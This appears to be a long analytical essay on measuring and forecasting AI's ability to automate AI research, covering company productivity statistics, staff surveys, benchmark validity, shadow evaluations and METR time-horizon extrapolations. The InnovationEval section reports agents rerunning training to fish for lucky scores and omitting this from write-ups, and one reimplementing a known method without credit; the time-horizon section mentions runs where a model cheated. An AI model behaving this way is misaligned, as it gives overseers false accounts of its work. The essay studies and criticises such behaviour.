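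The acceleration itself is also open to doubt. METR points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

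### Why activity is not output

Code is the easiest kind of research activity to count. Chan and colleagues cited a figure of 50% for the share of Google's new code generated by AI. Bodkin and colleagues, writing later in 2026, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all put their shares at 75% or more. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

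The share of code written by AI does not measure whether that code was worth writing. A company can reach 80% if its staff write as much code as before and AI adds four lines for each of theirs.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, people still wrote 1.6 times as much as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all the code. That does not fit well with Anthropic's description of engineers who now mostly direct and review. Perhaps Claude's share is well above 80%, or the typical engineer differs from the average, or some of the code credited to people came from AI. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

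Useful work by an AI can be worth less than the time a person would have needed to do it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on these bugs. Anthropic benefited from having fewer errors, which may be worth far less than four years of an engineer's salary.

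Figures for agents' working hours can be mistaken for measures of output. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that spend eight hours failing to fix the same bug add four agent-workdays. Fortune nevertheless reported that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

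OpenAI's November report divides its evidence into inputs, the research process and outputs. Across the published figures from both companies, the changes are largest for inputs, smaller for the research process and smallest for outputs.

| Company | What the figure measures | Stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents' daily running time per researcher | Input | About 11-fold, May to October 2026 |
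| OpenAI | Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | Process | 2-fold, March to October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Annual growth in its capability index since August 2025 | Output | 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since late 2024 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer | Process | 8-fold, 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Anthropic | Annual growth in its capability index | Output | 1.9-fold, before and after October 2025 |

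The OpenAI output figure comes from iXBT, which gives 16.4 index points a year for OpenAI's internal version of the index and 14 for Epoch AI's estimate. The comparison is rough because the versions and periods differ. It also doesn't measure what agents contributed. If new ideas are getting harder to find, OpenAI might have needed the agents just to maintain its old pace.

Part of the difference comes from bottlenecks. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, and experiments still compete for it. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

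### What staff believe about their own productivity

Instead of counting code, companies can ask researchers how much AI helps them, but people can be badly wrong about this. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

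This result is too old to show whether today's agents slow people down. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The trial also covered maintenance of mature software, not AI research. It still shows that self-reports can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

Self-reported gains have since grown much larger. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview gave them four times the output they would have had without AI, though Anthropic expected the true effect to be somewhat lower. By October, staff in informal Slack polls estimated the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain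 is not the same as the whole company's.

METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

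METR's own survey, published in May, asked about the value of work rather than its quantity. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, probably because they remembered the 2025 trial. METR suspects that the survey's answers are too high.

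OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team indifferent between 60 people with agents and 100 without them would be about 1.7 times as productive with agents (1 / 0.6) if output were proportional to team size. The figure would be lower if adding people brings diminishing returns. It would be about 1.3 if output grew with the square root of team size.

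By the same reasoning, a team whose members were really 12 times as productive should be willing to give up more than 90% of its colleagues. The staff worked at different companies and the trade was hypothetical, but asking people what they would give up seems to produce more sober answers than asking them for a multiplier.

### Naam's reading of the task data

Naam draws a sceptical conclusion from the same OpenAI data that others cite as evidence of rapid progress. In a September guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he pointed out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. He estimated that they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. Using the November data and adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts this task length at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes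 for Google, which had released a similar chart.

Naam contrasts the companies' figures with what benchmarks imply. METR's 80% horizon has roughly doubled with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extending that pattern to the newest models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

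Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure time. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers' speed, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam's benchmark figure is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

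The 80% standard also affects the result. In OpenAI's data, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 86% on the shortest tasks in the first seven months of the year to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks in October. A small change in the required success rate therefore changes the horizon a lot. At a 50% standard, OpenAI's October horizon would probably be around two hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tests. That gap is about eightfold, which is small enough that the difference between an expert and an ordinary programmer could explain it.

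Progress also looks faster at lower success rates. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Unless a change in the mix of tasks explains this, the length of task they could complete at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. The data are therefore consistent with slow progress in reliability and fast progress in the hardest tasks that agents sometimes finish.

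Occasional success is enough when attempts take little time or money to run and check, but a months-long project with nobody checking the intermediate steps needs reliability, so Naam's reading is more relevant there. Some of the interventions he counts against the agents may have been unnecessary, though, because a researcher might step in to save time even when the agent would have succeeded alone.

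### Why companies publish, and what they hold back

OpenAI argues that the public needs to know how AI is changing research inside AI companies to have a say in how AI develops. It wants the law to require companies to report figures on this, and hopes that publishing its own will encourage shared standards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its index and plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

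Critics point to a conflict of interest. When OpenAI announced its automated research intern, Gear Live (2026) observed that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The same figures help to sell products. OpenAI repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay that argues customers will spend more as they find more value in AI. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when it invited METR in, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

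Chan and colleagues warn that companies may never publish weak test results. Companies may also be reluctant to show that people working with AI do much better than AI alone, since this would undermine claims about autonomous agents.

Companies have incentives both to exaggerate their figures and to understate them. A high figure can attract investors, but it can also alarm the public, trigger a company's own safety rules or invite regulation. It is therefore hard to correct for bias by lowering every number. Specific admissions, such as the 25% success rate on inference code, are probably more trustworthy than a headline figure, because a company that wanted only to impress would have left them out.

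Outside review solves part of the problem. METR reached its own conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says its AI may soon double the pace of progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing exactly what causes the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

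Protecting information from competitors can justify withholding details of training methods and unreleased models, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold facts about the measurements themselves. A company could publish how often its AI judge agrees with people, or how the mix of delegated tasks changed each month, without revealing its training methods.

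## Testing whether a proxy tracks real research ability

A benchmark score or company statistic helps a forecaster only if systems that do better on it also do better research. Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence, which they must infer from tests, so they look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies these to AI agents. Content validity is whether a test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score. Scores should also agree with tests of related abilities (convergent evidence) but not with tests of unrelated ones (discriminant evidence). Predictive validity is whether the score predicts performance outside the test.

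Bean and others reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of validity and only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test when comparing models (cited in Zhu, 2026, *One Capability or Many?*).

### Does the test cover the work?

A forecaster can check a test's content by comparing the tasks it requires with those that make up AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent has to think of changes to the training code, implement them, run them and tell a real gain from noise. It doesn't have to find a problem, collect data, keep a large cluster running or decide whether a result deserves a follow-up. METR adds that pretraining is only one part of AI research, and that how faster progress in pretraining combines with progress elsewhere is an open question. The contest's record also lists only the ideas that worked, so readers can learn little from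 it about how people or agents recognise and drop bad ideas.

A benchmark can cover most of a researcher's work and still be a poor measure of the value of an agent's research. Choosing a question, for example, might take 5% of a researcher's hours but largely determine whether the project is worth anything, and a benchmark could cover the other 95% without testing that choice.

Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage went to the tendency to make things up and 31% to reliable performance, while autonomous AI development got none. The zero now understates coverage, since benchmarks such as the Vals RSI Index test parts of AI development. But these benchmarks mostly test the ability to improve a metric that someone else chose.

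Company records cover real work, but they have gaps. OpenAI's success rates, for example, include only the tasks that researchers delegated to an agent, so they leave out tasks that researchers thought it could not do.

Anyone can check a benchmark's content as soon as it is released, because the check requires no test results. The check can show that a proxy is too narrow, but a benchmark could include every kind of research task and still use a poor scoring method.

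### Why unrelated benchmarks agree

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and benchmarks for other abilities should rank them differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks (17 for capabilities and 39 for safety). They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models, and compared pairs that shared a label with pairs that did not.

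Capability benchmarks with different labels often ranked models as similarly as those with the same label, so a "reasoning" ranking was hard to distinguish from a "knowledge" ranking. Among safety benchmarks, even those with the same label often agreed only weakly. One test of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks with the same label.

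General ability can explain why unrelated benchmarks agree. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer models tend to have better data and training, which improve their scores on almost everything. If two benchmarks have nothing in common except general ability, and their correlations with it are *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other is

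*a* × *b*

If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.89 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.79 with each other. That is the average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data, so even a correlation that high does not show that two benchmarks measure the same specific skill.

Zhu took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. There were 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Zhu tested in two ways whether those four measure anything that a general score misses.

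The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The strongest factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the four professional benchmarks still did not form a separate factor. The adjustment lowered the main factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 Zhu had predicted, so Zhu reported the prediction as failed.

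In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error on the professional benchmarks by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). This improvement is small, since always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 on Zhu's rescaled scores. The extra factors also helped only with the linear methods, which fitted best, and increased the error with methods based on decision trees.

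The structural test showed no separate professional ability, while the predictive test showed that one general score loses some information. These results are compatible because the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to professional work.

For a forecaster, the predictive test is the more useful of the two. A research benchmark should predict research results better than a general index does, whether or not "research ability" is a separate thing inside a model. A benchmark that ranks models in almost the same order as the Epoch Capabilities Index adds little to a forecast, even if its tasks look much more like research.

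Desai and colleagues used only tasks with a single prompt and answer, so their results don't directly cover agents that run experiments. But shared format could easily be a problem there too, because most AI research benchmarks follow the same format and their results might agree because they all reward patient tuning. One check is to measure two abilities with the same two methods, as the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. For AI research, the four measures might be as follows.

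| | Automatic score | Expert grade |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Speed of the training code an agent writes | Review of that code by experienced engineers |
| Research judgement | Success at predicting which of two ideas will work | Grades for research plans on open questions |

If the proxies work, the two measures of judgement should agree with each other more than the two automatic scores do. If the automatic scores agree more, the results probably depend on the format more than on the ability.

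### Predicting something that has never happened

A predictive check usually compares scores on a proxy with later outcomes, as a school might compare entrance exam scores with students' grades a few years later. Months-long AI research projects have no such outcomes yet, and a forecaster cannot wait for them because the forecast has to come before the event. Faster AI progress is no better as a criterion because it is a lagging indicator, as METR (2026) points out.

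Forecasters can test a proxy against an intermediate criterion, a result that people can already observe and that is closer to the target than the proxy is, such as expert grades on a week-long research project. The results need to vary between systems. If every system fails, including those with the highest benchmark scores, nobody can tell whether the benchmark predicts anything. Forecasters should also record their predictions before they see the results, since it is easy to find a benchmark that fits afterwards.

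According to Zhu, Wan and others compared benchmarks built for particular occupations with general ones to see which better predicted scores on GDPval, a test made up of professional tasks. The occupational benchmarks predicted scores at least as well in most comparisons, but there were only ten models. With ten independent cases, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. Testing proxies for frontier AI research ability has the same problem, because only a few companies make frontier models and many of those models are similar.

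Even a precise result leaves a gap between the intermediate criterion and the target. Let *r* be the proxy's correlation with the criterion and *s* the criterion's correlation with the target. The correlation between the proxy and the target can then be anywhere in the range

*r* × *s* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

If *r* and *s* are both 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1. If they are both 0.7, the range starts slightly below zero, so the proxy might be uncorrelated with the target. Researchers can measure *r* today, but they have to guess *s* until some systems succeed at the target and others fail. This is a good reason to choose criteria as close to the target as possible, even if they are slow and expensive.

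### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest public tests so far, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an AI agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade its work, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

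One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables (such as spreadsheets) no longer resemble the data it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the language model) and further credits for GPU experiments. Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The graders used an AI conference's scales.

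| Criterion | Personas | Data for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting. Two failures give an upper bound of only 78% on the success rate, but the record of how the agents failed is more informative than the count.

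Both agents gave up on good ideas too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, often based on small or artificial datasets. It then concluded that no such detector could work, although it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

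The agents also responded badly to criticism. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. They never started over, even though the harness allowed it. Each used less than half of its API budget, and both ignored instructions on paper length. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the problems as poor judgement, uncreative responses to setbacks, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and a tendency to lose track of instructions.

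To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on data for tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent did clearly better at finding a realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in one harness explains the failure. However, two-thirds of the collaborators they surveyed thought that the harness might explain a failed run, and the team could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

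The survey was also a small test of how well experts, rather than benchmarks, predict results. Before seeing the results, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and 60% that the agents would find something of interest. Both forecasts were consistent with what happened, but two papers are too few to test a probability. The experts did much worse on engineering, where they underestimated how much of the work agents could already do. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen.

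The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the research question in a particular way, so they may have been harsher than usual. The team may also have been biased in choosing papers and reading the logs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that its core team is known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway progress. The team has published the reviews and some of the logs, and wants to include people who disagree with it in future tests. Bias matters less here because the scores were not close to acceptance.

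A bigger gap, I think, is the lack of a human comparison.

Nobody gave a skilled researcher the same question with the same six days and budget. The original authors took months, so a person might also have submitted a weak paper after six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since they left much of their budgets unspent and the graders mostly criticised the agents' judgement. A future test could include a paper by another human team on the same question, and an editor could rewrite that paper and the agents' paper in the same style so that the graders could not tell which was which.

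Blind peer review avoids some of these problems but has worse ones. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

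### Rediscovering a recent method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests research with an open-ended task and an objective score. Agents try to invent a training technique as good as one that humans have published but the agents have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

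On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over that method. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and its share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely.

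Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence turned against them. Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, yet the same model was misleading in Epoch AI's test. One possible reason is that Epoch AI gave the agents a score to raise, while the shadow evaluation did not. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't assume that an agent that is honest in one kind of research will be honest in another.

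Owen and Bye also tested models whose training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. No model matched the original paper's score, even when given the paper. Making a known idea work is therefore an obstacle for these agents, in addition to coming up with the idea.

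This standard uses only one technique, SDPO, and it is demanding because SDPO is a human success. Many researchers who try to invent a training technique find nothing worth publishing, and the comparison leaves out their failures. An agent could fall well short of SDPO and still do as well as a typical researcher with the same resources.

### Who judges hundreds of papers?

Shadow evaluations take experts days to grade, which keeps the samples small. A much larger experiment ran on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research, from August to November 2026. Agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers on computational topics such as post-training and how language models work internally. People set the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the experiments and analysed the results, according to Times Higher Education.

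The researchers then had two AI judges score 202 of the agents' papers and similar recent preprints by people. The judges did not know which papers the agents had written. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the average scores out of ten.

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
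|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The small gap in novelty scores is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that about 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The judges may have used too little of the ten-point scale, or given credit for small variations that the other measure did not count.

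The scores for rigour are also doubtful, because the judges rated the text of the papers. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that reviewers who followed up important criticisms by rerunning code and checking data overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases were not a random sample, so they don't show that half of the 936 papers were wrong. But a paper can evidently look careful and still have a serious error in its code. Laboratories also self-reported how much people had helped, which makes it harder to tell what the agents did alone.

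In a test of freelance projects reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. It still ranked the models in the right order. A judge like this could help to choose between two models, but it would be much less suitable for comparing AI with people, because any bias in favour of AI-written work would look like a real advantage for the AI.

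In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. This was the right verdict on two bad papers, but it doesn't show that the reviewer can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testers would need to give it good papers too.

To avoid relying on unreliable judges, Garikaparthi and colleagues score agents automatically with the evaluation code from the original papers, but this works only where a number can define success. Judging open-ended work may take longer than the research itself. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents spent a few weeks producing notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers concluded that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical work in those areas, but estimated that fully reviewing the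 output would take them months.

### How a good proxy stops working

A proxy can pass all these checks and fail them a year later. InnovationEval began to lose its original purpose before Owen and Bye published the results, because newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It could still test whether those models could implement the method, but not whether they could have invented it. One of the two papers in the shadow evaluations is now public too, so it will be of little use for testing future models.

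In February 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem benchmark that tests whether models can fix software bugs. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that scores above 84% must therefore have passed some of the faulty tests, perhaps because its solution happened to take the expected form or because it had memorized the answer. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may be evidence of more memorization rather than greater programming ability.

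Faults like these are common in tests of agents. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven out of ten popular benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Testers can easily find such faults by running an agent that does nothing. They can look for the reverse fault by submitting solutions they know are correct.

Training to the test is harder to detect, because the model does get better at the tasks. Suppose that in past models, every ten-point rise on a research benchmark went with a similar improvement in expert grades. If a company trains its next model on thousands of tasks like those in the benchmark, the score may rise by 20 points while the grades barely move. The earlier relationship was observed in models that had improved in general, not in models trained for this one test.

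Medicine uses proxies called surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. The drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the extra beats. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

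For AI research, the equivalent precaution is to recheck a proxy with new research questions on models that companies built after the benchmark became popular. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would make scores from different years misleading to compare, so testers can also run last year's model on this year's questions. If the old model scores 2 out of 6 on both sets and the new model scores 4 on the new set, the new model is probably better. If the old model also scores 4 on the new set, the new questions are probably easier.

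## Turning proxies into an estimate with a range

A forecaster with a well-tested proxy still has to turn its current value into a date. To do this, they must predict how the proxy will change and estimate what value of it corresponds to the target capability. For example, if the proxy is the length of coding task that AI can complete, the forecaster has to predict when AI will complete coding tasks that take people a month, and judge whether a system that could do so could also run a month-long research project.

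The inference from coding to research is usually weaker than the prediction about coding, because nobody can check it until some system succeeds at the research. Forecasters can check the coding prediction whenever a new model adds a point to the trend. The inference is also easy to miss, since a chart of the coding trend looks complete without it.

### How METR measures time horizons

Many of the best-known forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

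METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do them as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task (√(2 × 8) = 4). Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

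An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length *t* can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives 50% when *t* = *h*, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%, which is *h* / 4^(1/*k*).

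METR gives the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", and the model's 80% horizon is about four hours. If both figures were exact, *k* would be 1. The curve would then give the model a 9% chance on a 167-hour task, about a month's work, and a 99% chance only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. Both estimates are extrapolations. METR's suite has no month-long tasks, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks.

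An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help with only some of its failures.

METR also excludes work that someone could easily divide among several people. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

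The times for human experts are a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task is twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the hard tasks look too short and recent growth look too slow.

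### Where the measurements run out

The suite has few very long tasks, so estimates for the strongest models are rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

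METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lowest when those runs count as failures and highest when they count as successes. The lowest figure is probably the best guide to how much work a user would get from the model, but it may understate what the model could do if it stopped cheating.

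*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this result measures the target capability more closely than a longer coding horizon would.

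### From hours to dates

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a given length is

days = *D* × log₂(target / current)

where *D* is the doubling time in days. From 16 hours to a work month of 167 hours is log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

*D* depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR (2026) revised its task suite in January and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The revised horizons doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, and every 196.5 days since 2019. Several later estimates are close to four months. The table starts from 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart.

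| Horizon to reach | Doublings | *D* = 89 days | *D* = four months | *D* = 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work month) | 3.4 | 300 days, March 2027 | 410 days, June 2027 | 665 days, March 2028 |
| 500 hours (three months) | 5.0 | 440 days, July 2027 | 605 days, January 2028 | 975 days, January 2029 |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 7.0 | 620 days, January 2028 | 850 days, September 2028 | 1,370 days, February 2030 |

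The projected dates span almost three years, although every row starts from the same measurement. Using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest moves the work-month date back by a year and the work-year date back by two. With a four-month doubling time, the work-year date falls 14 or 15 months after the work-month date.

The forecast dates also depend on the required success rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the dates by two doublings, or eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. At the same rate, a 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon would move the dates by only about five months.

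All these dates assume that the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date. But doublings could get shorter if AI has begun to speed up AI research. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a work year in about 630 days instead of 850. If the pattern continued, the horizon would become infinite after about 1,220 days. That is absurd as a literal prediction, but it shows how a modest assumption about acceleration can produce a very early date.

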